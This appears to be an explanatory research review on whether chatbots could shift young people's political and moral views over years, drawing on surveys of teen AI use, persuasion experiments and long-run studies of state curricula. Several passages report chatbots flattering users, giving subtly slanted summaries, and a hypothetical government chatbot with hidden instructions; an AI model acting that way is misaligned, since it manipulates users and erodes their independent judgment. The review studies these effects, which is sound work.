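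About one in five U.S. teens told Pew they had used chatbots to get news. The share was 29% among Black teens, 20% among Hispanic teens and 15% among White teens. Adults may use AI more for this purpose. Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* reports that 53% of U.S. adults said in September 2025 that they never used language models to inform themselves about politics, which means 47% did at least occasionally. The questions aren't equivalent, because news includes sport and celebrities, and someone can ask about politics without wanting news.

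Moral questions are harder to find in the surveys. Common Sense Media's main list of uses has no item for moral questions, news or politics. Children probably raise some moral questions when they ask for advice, for example about who was right in a quarrel. Among children who use AI, 49% had asked it for advice about their future or goals, and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. That 37% is equivalent to about 32% of all children aged 9 to 17, yet only 12% of teens told Pew that they had used chatbots for "emotional support or advice". A teenager who asks a chatbot how to deal with an unfair teacher might say yes to the question about feelings or personal problems and no to Pew's. In the UK survey, 15% of undergraduates had used AI for friendship, company, advice or loneliness.

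Children also see AI answers they didn't ask for. Three quarters of those aged 9 to 17 had come across AI summaries in search results, more than the 67% who had used a chatbot. A pupil who looks up a strike or a war may therefore read an AI-written account while thinking they are doing an ordinary search.

### How far teenagers trust the answers

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, collected usable questionnaires from 152 pupils, aged 16 on average, at three secondary schools in Shanghai, and interviewed 15 of them. These pupils used chatbots mainly for schoolwork. One 16-year-old said that if she was unsure about a question and chose B, but the chatbot answered D, she would "definitely believe it". All but one of the interviewees had received bad answers, including invented references. Most kept using the chatbots anyway, and many blamed the way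 they had phrased their questions.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that trust was fairly high, but their questionnaire only weakly supports this. The average score was about 36, the midpoint of a scale with 12 items rated from 1 to 5. The interviewees may have been more trusting than the other participants because the researchers chose people with a lot of experience of chatbots. The scale also covered whether chatbots act in the user's best interest and whether users could depend on them completely, and a pupil could doubt both and still accept a chatbot's answer in physics.

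The interviews suggest that pupils who defer to a chatbot on exam questions may be more guarded when it comments on their lives. The girl who would believe the chatbot over her own answer also avoided telling it much about herself, in case it came to influence her emotions. Another pupil thought a chatbot's constant agreement gave only short-lived comfort. It isn't clear whether pupils would be deferential or guarded when a political question comes up in homework.

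Most interviewees thought they understood AI well but couldn't explain how it works beyond saying things like "it can chat". In the questionnaire, pupils' ratings of their own AI knowledge were barely related to their trust in AI (a correlation of 0.10, not statistically significant). Since pupils overrated their knowledge, schools can't tell from this result whether teaching them about AI would make them more cautious.

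### A chatbot that talks like a friend

The way a chatbot talks might affect how much young people trust it. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) had 284 U.S. children aged 11 to 15, and one parent of each, read two short conversations between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored the student's ideas. In one, the chatbot talked like a friend, told the student it cared and promised to be there "no matter what happens". In the other, it pointed out that AI has no feelings and gave similar advice in a more neutral tone. The participants didn't talk to a chatbot themselves.

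Among adolescents, 67% preferred the friendly chatbot, 14% preferred the neutral one and 19% liked both equally, excluding 31 who wanted neither or weren't sure. Parents choosing for their child chose the friendly one less often (53%) and the neutral one more often (29%). Adolescents also felt emotionally closer to the friendly chatbot (3.6 against 2.8 out of 5) and rated it slightly more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64). The trust result is less secure, because Kim and colleagues report that the differences in closeness, liking and humanness held up in further checks but don't mention trust.

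They also conclude that adolescents found the two styles about equally helpful, which is doubtful. The friendly chatbot scored 0.41 points higher on helpfulness, a larger lead than it had on trust. This difference probably failed to reach significance because of how the statistical models adjusted for age and other characteristics. The neutral chatbot was also rather stilted, with lines about what AI "knows" about students' feelings, so some participants may have preferred the friendly conversation because it was better written.

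Adolescents who preferred the friendly chatbot had more anxiety and worse family relationships than those who preferred the neutral one. The difference in family relationships was about half the typical spread between children. If friendliness makes a chatbot more influential, these adolescents might be affected most. But the experiment measured preference and trust, not influence, and the adults who discussed feminism enjoyed sycophantic conversations more but were not clearly swayed more by them.

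### Children who copied robots

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2018) tested whether children adopt a machine's answers. Children aged seven to nine had to pick which of several lines matched another in length, a task Solomon Asch used in the 1950s to study conformity. Alone, they got 87% right. When they sat with three small humanoid robots that sometimes all gave the same wrong answer, they got 75% right, and 74% of their mistakes matched the robots' answers. Adults went along with other people on this task but not with the robots.

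Children may therefore respond to machines differently from adults. However, the children could see the right answer, so some probably repeated the robots' answer without believing it. They also faced a unanimous group of robots, whereas a pupil doing homework usually uses one chatbot. A chatbot can also give reasons, which may make it more convincing than a robot that only names a line. The children were much younger than most pupils who write essays with AI.

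Neither this experiment nor the LearnLM trial in mathematics can show whether a teenager would adopt a chatbot's view on a question with no agreed answer. Researchers could test this directly by showing pupils the same argument from either a chatbot or a classmate, then asking for their own view in private a week later.

### Are young people easier to influence?

There are good reasons to think that AI can sway teenagers more easily than adults. Teenagers meet many political and moral questions for the first time at school, and some researchers think that views don't settle until early adulthood. In one persuasion experiment with adults, AI had a larger advantage over human persuaders among people who knew less about the issue.

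Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, argues from developmental research and consultations with experts that a chatbot that is always available and usually agrees gives adolescents less practice in revising their beliefs. Adolescents are especially sensitive to approval and rejection, and arguments with friends help them learn this skill. The argument is plausible, but this effect would lead teenagers to keep their existing views, not to all adopt the chatbot's.

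Their knowledge of AI is also limited. Only 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that AI can't tell true things from false ones, which Common Sense Media scored as the correct answer. That question is a poor test, because current models can often identify false statements, though they also make mistakes. Teaching about AI is patchy too. In May 2026, 26% of teens said a teacher had discussed in class how to judge whether information from AI is accurate. Two months earlier, 51% of a sample that included younger children said their school or a teacher had covered this. The second question was broader, so the figures may be more consistent than they look.

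On the other hand, most children still have people to ask. Common Sense Media asked them whom they would go to first.

| Subject | Trusted adult | AI chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schoolwork | 58% | 23% |
| Health or body | 73% | 12% |
| Feelings or personal problems | 56% | 5% |
| Decisions about the future | 75% | 5% |

Another 32% would take their feelings or problems to a friend. A parent or friend who disagrees with a chatbot could undo some of its influence, which can't happen in a ten-minute experiment. But this protection is uneven. The share who would ask a chatbot first about schoolwork rises from 14% at ages 9 to 12 to 38% at 16 and 17. Among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, 16% would ask a chatbot first about their feelings, compared with 2% of the happiest. Parents also aren't always aware that their teen uses chatbots. In the Pew survey, 51% of parents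 thought their teen used them, while 64% of teens said they did, and 42% of parents had never talked with their teen about chatbots.

Many young people are also wary of AI. Common Sense Media's *Research Reveals Teens' Distrust In Tech Companies and AI-Generated Content* reports an earlier survey in which 73% of teens wanted labels on AI content. CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework* reports that in RAND's survey, 78% of students who didn't use AI thought it harmed critical thinking, as did 60% of those who used it. So wariness doesn't stop many students from using AI. It may not do much to keep AI from shifting their opinions either, since adults who recognized a chatbot's slant shifted about as much as those who didn't.

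Teenagers would probably change their opinions at least as much as adults during a single conversation with a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject. The adult experiments are much less useful for predicting how much of that change would remain after weeks of lessons, family meals and arguments with friends.

### Why researchers rarely run such experiments with minors

Even a questionnaire takes more work when the participants are under 18. An independent ethics committee gave Pew's survey a full board review because of the risks of surveying minors, and Pew had to recruit teens through their parents. In Shanghai, Qiu and colleagues approached four schools, one of which refused, and then needed parents' consent. They give this as a reason for their small sample. Families who agree to take part may also be more comfortable with AI than those who don't.

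Experiments that test whether a chatbot changes children's opinions raise a further problem, because researchers can't promise parents that their child will leave with the same views as before. Researchers who deceive adults about a chatbot's slant can explain it afterwards, but this didn't undo the shift in opinion in the writing-assistant experiment, and in other studies part of the shift lasted for weeks.

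Safety measures can also remove the effect that researchers want to study, as the human checks in the LearnLM trial could have done. Neugnot-Cerioli notes that chatbots can change substantially while researchers are collecting data, and waiting for schools and parents to agree to a study makes this more likely.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by testing ordinary chatbots that haven't been told to persuade. A school could randomly give some classes a chatbot's summary of a historical event and others a textbook's, then ask all the pupils for their views. Most pupils already use AI for schoolwork, so the experiment would add little to the influence they already encounter.

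## How schooling has shaped adults' values in the past

ChatGPT is only four years old, and the longest follow-up of people persuaded by a chatbot covered ten months. School curricula are the best available comparison for longer periods, because governments have often changed what pupils learn and researchers have surveyed those pupils as adults. Like a widely used chatbot, a curriculum gives many young people the same account of a subject. However, pupils can't opt out of it, and some of the governments in these studies set out to change what pupils believed.

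### How to separate a curriculum from everything else

Adults who went to school in different years differ in much more than their textbooks, so researchers look for a curriculum that changed for some birth years or regions and not for others. In an invented example, one province introduces new politics textbooks for pupils who start high school in 2008, while another keeps the old ones. Years later, researchers ask people from both provinces to rate their trust in the government from 1 to 5.

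| Province | Started high school in 2007 | Started in 2008 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New textbooks from 2008 | 3.0 | 3.4 | +0.4 |
| Old textbooks throughout | 3.2 | 3.3 | +0.1 |

Trust rose by 0.1 even where the textbooks stayed the same, so the estimated effect of the new textbooks is 0.3. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that trust would have risen equally in both provinces without the reform. A local corruption scandal wouldn't necessarily spoil the comparison, because it would probably affect pupils a year apart similarly.

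### Three years of new politics textbooks in China

Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (*Curriculum and Ideology*, 2017) applied this method to a reform that Chinese provinces introduced at different times between 2004 and 2010. The government wanted the new high school politics textbooks to shape pupils' views. The books presented the government as bound by the rule of law, taught that political participation is orderly only under the Communist Party's leadership, and warned that markets left alone cause instability and widen income gaps. In 2013, the researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, some of whom had used the old books and some the new ones.

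Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, rated China as more democratic and were more skeptical of free markets. These shifts were about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. For each view, the researchers also calculated a persuasion rate, which is the share of students who held the view because of the textbooks among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate was 8%.

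The government didn't achieve all its aims. The textbooks had no clear effect on national or ethnic identity, and students' views on the environment moved slightly away from what the government wanted, though the change wasn't statistically significant. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general didn't change either, which suggests that the lessons on government raised trust in officials specifically rather than making students more trusting overall.

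Some students may have given the answers they thought the authorities wanted, but 65% rated their trust in local government at 3 or lower out of 5, so many were willing to be critical. The sample is a more serious limitation. Only 18.6% of undergraduates responded, and Peking University admits students who are exceptionally good at learning from textbooks. Its students also have a reputation for being liberal, which could have made them harder to persuade. None had left high school more than about four years earlier, so the study can't show whether the shifts last into middle age.

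The shifts are similar in size to the one Shu and colleagues found among adults who read two of GPT-4o's default history summaries (d = 0.14). But those adults gave their opinions straight after reading, so the similarity doesn't mean two summaries are as influential as a three-year course.

Two further results are relevant to chatbots. Students who followed foreign media changed their views about as much as the others, so access to other views gave no clear protection. Science students, for whom the politics exam mattered less, also changed their views about as much on most topics. This suggests that teaching may not need high stakes to shift students' views, although even the science students had to take a test on the material.

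### Attitudes half a century later

In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) studied a much longer period. They used surveys from 1996 and 2006 in which 5,300 Germans answered seven questions about Jews. They counted people as committed antisemites if they strongly agreed that Jews have too much influence, are partly to blame for their own persecution and exploit their status as victims.

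Germans born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites than other Germans, whose rate was 3.6%. Part of this gap exists because later generations are less antisemitic in general. Compared only with others born before 1950, the 1930s group was still 3.9 points more likely to be committed antisemites, a large gap for attitudes measured more than fifty years after the Nazi regime fell.

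It is hard to tell how much of this was due to school. Nazi schooling covered all of Germany, so the researchers mainly had to compare people by birth year. People born in the 1930s also lived through bombing and defeat as children, and the youngest were six when the war ended. Those who were old enough had to join the Hitler Youth, and the whole generation heard the same ideas from radio, film and often their parents. The number of radios, cinema seats and Nazi Party members in a town didn't predict how much more antisemitic this generation was. Voigtländer and Voth take this as a sign that school and the Hitler Youth mattered most, but they can't separate the two.

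The effect depended on what people in an area already believed. The researchers estimate that being born in the 1930s raised the share of committed antisemites by about 4 points where antisemitic parties had won no votes before the First World War, and by about 8 points where those parties had averaged 10% of the vote. The same indoctrination therefore shifted attitudes across the country while making regions less alike. If chatbots work similarly, a shared slant could strengthen opinions where families already hold them and do little elsewhere.

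The attitudes may also have passed to later generations. People born after 1945, and even those born after 1975, were also especially antisemitic in towns where this generation was. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for how the towns had voted before 1914, though the towns could have differed in other ways.

Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella (2016), in *Long-Lasting Effects of Socialist Education*, made a more precise comparison for East Germany. Children there started school in September if they had turned six by May 31, while those who turned six later waited another year. So when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and the schools changed, two pupils born a few days apart could differ by a year of socialist education. The researchers compared people born before and after the cutoff, then subtracted the same difference among West Germans, in case starting school later had its own effect.

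By their early thirties, East Germans with one year less socialist education were about 2 percentage points more likely to have a college degree, in a region where about 15% had one. Among men born between 1974 and 1977, those with a year less were also 2.1 points more likely to have a job, and they worked 1.5% longer hours. Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella think socialist schooling had discouraged initiative. Teachers had to follow a detailed plan for each week, and pupils memorized theories without debating them. In grades 7 to 10, nearly 14% of lessons were in subjects devoted to socialism.

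That explanation is plausible, but the surveys covered jobs and degrees, not values. The men may have done better because they learned more useful skills, such as English, in Western-style lessons. Women's employment and hours showed no such effect, and the researchers think career breaks for children may have hidden it. The study is good evidence that a single year of different schooling can have effects more than fifteen years later, but only weak evidence that it changed what people believed.

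### Changing one belief without changing others

In one U.S. case, governments changed what schools taught without trying to build support for themselves. Arold (2022), in *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom*, studied changes in state science standards, which set out what public schools should teach. Between 2000 and 2009, 22 states expanded their coverage of evolution and 15 reduced it. To measure coverage, Arold used a score from 0 (evolution left out or treated unscientifically) to 1 (very thorough coverage).

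Moving from 0 to 1 raised the share of evolution questions that final-year pupils answered correctly by 5.8 percentage points, from an average of 32%. Among more than 1,800 adults in a separate survey, it raised the share who believed that humans developed from earlier animals by 33.3 percentage points, from an average of 58%. It had no detectable effect on belief in God, churchgoing or political views.

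Belief changed much more than knowledge, which is odd. The reported p-value of 0.003 implies a confidence interval of roughly 11 to 55 points, so the true effect could be as small as a third of the estimate. Most states were also well above 0. Arold estimates that if all states adopted very thorough standards, belief in evolution would rise by about a fifth, or 12 points. Even that would be a large effect for one topic in a biology course, and it appeared among adults, some of whom had left school a decade or more earlier.

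The lessons had the largest effect on people raised as mainline Protestants, who tended to have moderate views on evolution. They had less effect on people raised as Evangelicals, who often rejected it, and on people raised without a religion, who mostly accepted it already. In Germany, by contrast, indoctrination worked best where people already agreed with it. One possible reason is that people either accept evolution or don't, whereas a prejudice can keep getting stronger.

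Religious belief can change when lessons address it directly. *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?* (Arold, Woessmann and Zierow, 2022) examines German states that ended compulsory religious instruction and let pupils take ethics instead. According to *The Long Reach of Religious Education*, a summary of the research, affected pupils were less religious as adults by 7% of a standard deviation, and the share who called themselves religious fell by 2.9 percentage points.

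In China, too, lessons about government changed trust in officials but not trust in general. If chatbots follow this pattern, a slanted answer about rent control would change a student's view of rent control and perhaps little else. A broader change in outlook would probably require the same slant across many subjects, which is rare in a curriculum reform but possible with a chatbot that students use for everything.

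### Courses and teachers that changed little

Most civics teaching is less intense than Chinese politics lessons, and several studies have found that it barely affects attitudes. In 1968, the political scientists Kenneth Langton and Kent Jennings reported on 1,669 final-year students at 97 U.S. high schools. Those who had taken civics courses were hardly more tolerant, interested in politics or confident that they could influence the government than those who hadn't. The courses seemed to affect Black students more, and Langton and Jennings suggested this was because the lessons mostly repeated what white students had already heard elsewhere.

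That study compared students whose courses the researchers had not assigned. In a later experiment, Donald Green and colleagues randomly assigned 59 high school classes, with more than 1,000 students, to ordinary civics lessons or a fuller course on constitutional rights. They reported in 2011 that the fuller course increased students' knowledge of civil liberties but not their support for them.

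The political views of teachers may matter even less. In 2008, Mack Mariani and Gordon Hewitt reported that U.S. students at colleges with more liberal professors hadn't moved further left over the course of their degrees than students elsewhere. But students hear from many professors and can discount one whose politics are obvious. A single chatbot that answers questions in every course would be harder to discount, especially if its slant is as subtle as the one in GPT-4o's history summaries.

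These null results are a useful check on the more dramatic studies. Researchers have good reason to study extreme regimes and sharp reforms, where effects are easier to detect, so the best-known findings probably overstate the effect of ordinary teaching. Chatbots that nobody has told to persuade may resemble an ordinary civics course more than Nazi schooling.

### Whether views formed in youth last

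The theory of impressionable years holds that people's political views are easiest to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, and change much less afterwards. *How are an individual's political values formed?* (2026) puts this period at ages 18 to 25. Krosnick and Alwin (1989), in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, tested the theory against a rival theory that people become gradually more resistant to change throughout their lives. They used U.S. election surveys, conducted between 1956 and 1980, that interviewed the same adults more than once.

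Krosnick and Alwin used statistical models to separate real changes of view from random variation in people's answers, and found that the youngest adults' views were the least stable. The results supported the impressionable years theory over the gradual one. However, each set of interviews lasted only a few years, so the researchers compared young adults with older ones instead of following the same people through life, and the surveys included no schoolchildren. Some later studies found that people become easier to persuade again in old age.

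Young adults' views may change more than older adults' because young adults give new information more weight, or only because they have more new experiences, such as leaving home or starting work. *Opening "Openness to Change"* tested these explanations using Watergate, the scandal that forced President Richard Nixon to resign in 1974. Young adults' attitudes responded more even though people of all ages lived through the scandal, which supports the idea that the young give new information more weight.

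If the theory is right, university students may be more open to lasting influence than people twice their age, who made up much of the sample in many chatbot experiments. The implications for younger pupils are less clear. Many of the Germans born in the 1930s were under ten when the Nazi regime ended, but in East Germany, the effect on college degrees seemed to weaken among those who were youngest when the schools changed. Openness to change could also make a chatbot's influence temporary, since a student whose views it has moved at 16 may change them again at 20.

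### Friends, spouses and fifty years of politics

The Bennington College studies followed the same people over a long period. Bennington was a new women's college in Vermont in the 1930s, and most of its students came from rich, conservative families, while most of its teachers were liberal. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb surveyed the students between 1935 and 1939. In a mock vote before the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students chose the Republican, Alf Landon, compared with 15% of third- and fourth-year students.

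Newcomb thought the college's social life shaped students' views at least as much as its lessons did. Liberal students tended to be popular and to hold leadership positions, so new students who wanted to fit in had a reason to adopt their views. Students who remained conservative were often closer to their families or less involved in the college.

Newcomb and others contacted the women again in about 1960 and 1984. Most had stayed liberal. In 1984, about three quarters preferred the Democrat Walter Mondale to Ronald Reagan, who won the election by a landslide. Their husbands and friends seem to have helped maintain these views. In the 1960 follow-up, women who had married conservatives were more likely than those with liberal husbands to have become conservative again.

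It's hard to tell how much the women's surroundings shaped their views, because they and their families helped choose those surroundings. The women may have married men who already shared their politics, and families who picked an experimental college may have been more open to new ideas than other rich families. The study also covers a few hundred women from one college, with no randomly chosen comparison group.

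Even so, the results suggest why a short conversation with a chatbot and four years at college could have very different long-term effects. A student who becomes more liberal at college also makes friends there who will keep agreeing with her, whereas using a chatbot doesn't bring her new friends. Her existing friends may still reinforce the chatbot's slant if they use similar chatbots.

### How chatbots differ from a state curriculum

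In most of the curriculum studies, a government set lessons for every pupil and tested pupils on them. The table shows how chatbots differ from such a curriculum and how each difference probably affects their long-term influence relative to it.

| | State curriculum | Chatbot | Probable effect on influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obligation | Compulsory, with exams | Mostly optional | Smaller |
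| Support from elsewhere | Often youth groups, media and official propaganda | No coordinated campaign | Smaller |
| Stability | The same books for years | New versions every few months | Smaller, unless the slant stays the same |
| Source | Pupils know who wrote it | Many users don't notice a slant | Larger |
| Duration and range | A few subjects, until the end of school | Any subject, possibly for life | Larger |
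| Fit to the user | One text for everyone | Replies to each person's question | Larger for each person, but less convergence |
| Reach | One country or region | Many countries | More people shifted in the same direction |

Frequent updates matter less if successive models have a similar slant. Models from different companies produce similar assessments of U.S. presidents, so a student who switched between them would still get a fairly consistent message. A curriculum also changes less than it appears to when teachers keep their old habits. In China, teachers used much the same methods after the reform, even though the government had wanted less memorization.

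The difference in reach matters especially for convergence. The reform in China could make Chinese students' views more alike, but not more like Brazilian students' views. Students in both countries can use the same chatbot. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI suggestions made Indian participants' writing more Western, which shows how a shared chatbot could reduce differences between countries. It's still unknown whether this happens with opinions, since a chatbot may answer differently in another language or adapt to what the user already thinks.

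Some of the differences could disappear if a government required schools to use one chatbot, gave it hidden instructions and based exams on its explanations. The chatbot would then be compulsory, like a state curriculum, but its replies would be fitted to each pupil. The Chinese textbooks would be a closer comparison for such a chatbot than for the ones most students now choose themselves.

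## What short studies can say about decades and generations

Researchers were able to survey former pupils in China and East Germany years after their lessons changed. Nobody can do that yet for people who grew up with chatbots, so any claim about decades has to be extrapolated from much shorter studies. The extrapolation depends most on whether small effects accumulate.

### One conversation a month

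Suppose a student discusses the same issue with a slanted chatbot once a month, and each conversation moves her opinion 4 points on a 100-point scale. Suppose also that 40% of the shift remains after a month, which is about what Hackenburg and colleagues found among UK adults. She would keep 1.6 points from the first conversation, and the second would bring her total shift to 5.6 points.

If each effect keeps losing 60% a month, the total levels off:

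$$4\,(1 + 0.4 + 0.4^2 + \dots) = \frac{4}{1 - 0.4} \approx 6.7$$

If the remaining 40% never fades, each past conversation permanently adds 1.6 points. The total just after the twelfth conversation is then 4 + 11 × 1.6 = 21.6 points. A student who started in the middle of the scale would reach the end in about two and a half years.

In the longest follow-up of AI persuasion, 14% of the effect remained after five to ten months. The middle row of the table shows an intermediate scenario in which 40% of the effect remains after one month and 14% after seven, with steady fading from the first month on.

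| After the first month, the effect | Total after 2 conversations | After 12 | After 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps fading at the same rate | 5.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Fades more slowly | 5.6 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Stops fading | 5.6 | 21.6 | 98.4 |

These cases are identical for the first month, so telling them apart requires a longer follow-up with precise estimates. In *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), GPT-3.5 argued for legal kidney markets in conversations of about four minutes with U.S. adults, aged 41 on average. The difference from a control group was d = 0.42 immediately, 0.26 after a week, 0.14 after seven weeks and 0.13 after eighteen (Sheen's test statistic implies about 0.18 for the last one). The effect seems to have levelled off at about a third of its original size. But only 350 of the 632 participants answered the last survey, and the confidence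 interval for the eighteen-week estimate runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.4, so the effect could have vanished or hardly faded.

Researchers could distinguish the first and last cases in the table with far fewer people if they repeated the conversation. Two months after a single conversation, the two cases differ by only 1 point. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers would need about 15,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. After twelve monthly conversations, the cases differ by 15 points, and just over 60 people per group would be enough.

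### Why the effects may not add up

The calculation assumes that every conversation has the same effect and pushes in the same direction. Neither is likely over years of schooling.

Chatbots, like arguments, lose their novelty. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek friendship with users or keep its distance. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. This loss of appeal doesn't necessarily mean a loss of influence, since people can find a chatbot dull and still accept its arguments.

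Students may also learn to resist a chatbot's influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning before the conversation gave some protection, although a general warning had no detectable effect when a chatbot argued about economics. Over several years, students could notice a chatbot's slant themselves and start to discount it.

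Other sources can shift opinions the opposite way. If the student in the example alternated between two chatbots with opposite slants, she would stay within 4 points of where she started, even if part of each effect was permanent.

Two findings by Conlon and Schwardmann make it less likely that sycophancy will steadily polarize students' opinions. Leading models were not becoming more sycophantic over time, and AI advice narrowed disagreement more among people who used AI often. But frequent users may differ from other people in other ways, so the second finding doesn't show that using AI often protects them from polarization.

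Students could also choose the chatbot that flatters them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not prefer more sycophancy. But in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that 54.6% of 500 people preferred a sycophantic chatbot to a neutral or a challenging one. Those people were discussing personal problems, so they may have cared more about being understood than about getting a good answer.

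### Experiments with repeated conversations

No published experiment appears to have had people discuss the same political question with a chatbot for weeks and tracked whether the shift in their opinions grew. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) calls its last experiment longitudinal, but each participant had only one conversation. The researchers assigned 1,104 U.S. Democrats to talk for five minutes with a chatbot that played a typical Republican or with one that debated cats and dogs. The first group then felt 9.75 points warmer towards Republicans than the second, on a scale from 0 to 100. A week later the difference was 1.03 points and no longer statistically significant. An analysis based on ranks, which suits these data better because many people gave ratings near zero, suggests that about 21% of the effect remained.

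If every weekly conversation had this effect, and the effect always faded this fast, the total would level off at 11 or 12 points, barely more than after a single conversation. Lira Luttges and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

Kirk and colleagues tested repeated conversations, and half of their participants discussed UK policy debates. But the main results concern participants' relationship with AI and their well-being, not their views on those policies. The closest result to an opinion shift is that after a month, people who had used the friendlier versions believed more strongly that AI is conscious, by 4.9 points out of 100. Among 1,506 other adults who had talked to the model only once, a month earlier, the difference was 0.9 points and not statistically significant.

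Kirk and colleagues conclude that this belief shifts only with repeated use. But the two groups also differed in how recently they had used the model. People in the first group had just finished a month of daily conversations, while those in the second had talked to it only once, a month earlier. That one conversation could have produced a similar shift that then faded. Adding a group whose only conversation took place on the last day would show whether repetition mattered.

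In another trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 U.S. adults to discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot in twelve sessions over three weeks, or to use no chatbot. Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, those who used the sycophantic one became more inclined to ask it for advice relative to friends and family (d = 0.19). This difference appeared early and persisted without growing much. Participants' certainty in their own views stayed flat or fell slightly, which is evidence against a steady buildup of conviction, at least over three weeks.

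A smaller study gives some reason to think people could come to depend more on a chatbot's judgment. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge whether news items were real, discuss them with GPT-4o and then judge new items alone. Over a month, agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, and accuracy on the new items after the discussion fell by 15.3%. But everyone used the AI and each phase used different items, so tiredness or harder items could explain the drop, especially as people's unaided accuracy before each discussion didn't change significantly.

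Other long trials have measured different outcomes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks, and the researchers measured loneliness and emotional dependence. Teng and colleagues, whose follow-up lasted about two weeks, say longer studies are needed to show what happens over months or years.

### Why waiting would not be enough

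Following students for decades wouldn't by itself show how chatbots had changed them. So many students use AI that few nonusers remain for comparison, and those few still read AI-written text and talk to classmates who use chatbots. If chatbots shift users' opinions by 0.14 standard deviations and indirectly shift nonusers' opinions by 0.05 in the same direction, comparing the two groups will show an effect of only 0.09.

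People who avoid AI also differ from those who use it. According to *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025), early-career scientists and those working outside the English-speaking world increased their use of AI fastest. Comparing their writing with that of scientists who use less AI would partly measure the effects of language and career stage. A comparison of pupils could have the same problem if, for example, poorer pupils rely on chatbots more.

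Age, period and cohort effects are also hard to separate. If a survey in 2040 finds that people born in 2015 are more liberal than people born in 1990, the reason could be that the younger group grew up with chatbots, or that they are 25 instead of 50. Comparing both groups at 25 removes the age difference, but then one set of answers dates from 2015 and the other from 2040, and much else will have happened in between. Because birth year equals survey year minus age, a rise of one point per birth year looks exactly like a rise of one point per calendar year combined with a fall of one point per year of age. The curriculum studies could avoid this problem because some pupils got new lessons while others of the same age didn't, whereas ChatGPT became available in many countries at once.

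Models also change during a study, so an early trend can be misleading. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analyzed unscripted speech in 824,634 podcast episodes. They compared words that ChatGPT favors with combinations of other words that had followed the same trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, speakers used "delve" 44% more than expected 13 to 18 months after the release, but 15% less than expected in the last six months of the data. By then newer models had replaced GPT-3.5, and many people had come to see the word as a sign of AI text. Extrapolating from the first 18 months would have given the wrong direction for "delve", although "showcase" and "meticulous" stayed more common than expected.

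Almost everyone has been exposed to chatbots, so researchers studying opinions could compare issues instead of comparing people. If public opinion moved on issues where chatbots have a consistent slant, but not on similar issues where they don't, chatbots would be a more plausible cause. The slant and the change in opinion could still have a common source, such as the news.

### What pupils may pass on

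Today's pupils will become teachers and parents. Suppose chatbots shift one generation's opinions by 4 points, and each generation passes on half of its shift (both figures are invented). If chatbots have no further influence, the shift falls to 2 points among their children and 1 among their grandchildren. If chatbots add another 4 points in every generation, the total shift approaches 8 points. As with monthly conversations, the long-term result depends on how much of the shift people retain and whether chatbots keep adding to it.

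In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested how strategies pass between laboratory "generations," using 1,155 paid participants. Players earned points by choosing a path through a network, and the best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. Each population had five generations of eight players, and after the first generation, each player learned from a player in the previous one. In half of the 30 populations, the first generation included three machine players that had discovered the best strategy.

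Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered this strategy independently. In nine of the 15 populations that had started with machines, people were still using it in the last generation, long after the machines had gone.

A machine's idea can therefore outlast the machine, but this idea had an obvious payoff. Players saw how many points others had earned before choosing whom to copy, and 90% of the first learners chose a machine. People have no such score for comparing opinions about taxation or abortion. In the researchers' simulation, machines had no such lasting effect when learners copied someone at random. But people don't choose their role models at random, and the students at Bennington College had a social reason to copy their most popular peers.

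Pupils' writing could also pass on a chatbot's influence by becoming training data for later models. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), a study of unscripted speech, describes this loop for vocabulary. It found that people were using more of the words that AI uses unusually often, but some of those words may already have been spreading. In that case, models would have amplified a trend they had learned from human language. To establish the cause, researchers would have to follow individual speakers and record how much AI language each one encountered.

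### A model of lock-in

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this kind of loop could make a population settle on a false belief and become too confident to abandon it. In their mathematical model, many users and one chatbot try to estimate an unknown number. Users gather their own imperfect evidence, and the chatbot learns from all of their beliefs and reports back. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the chatbot. Counting the same evidence twice makes them more confident, and the chatbot then learns from that increased confidence.

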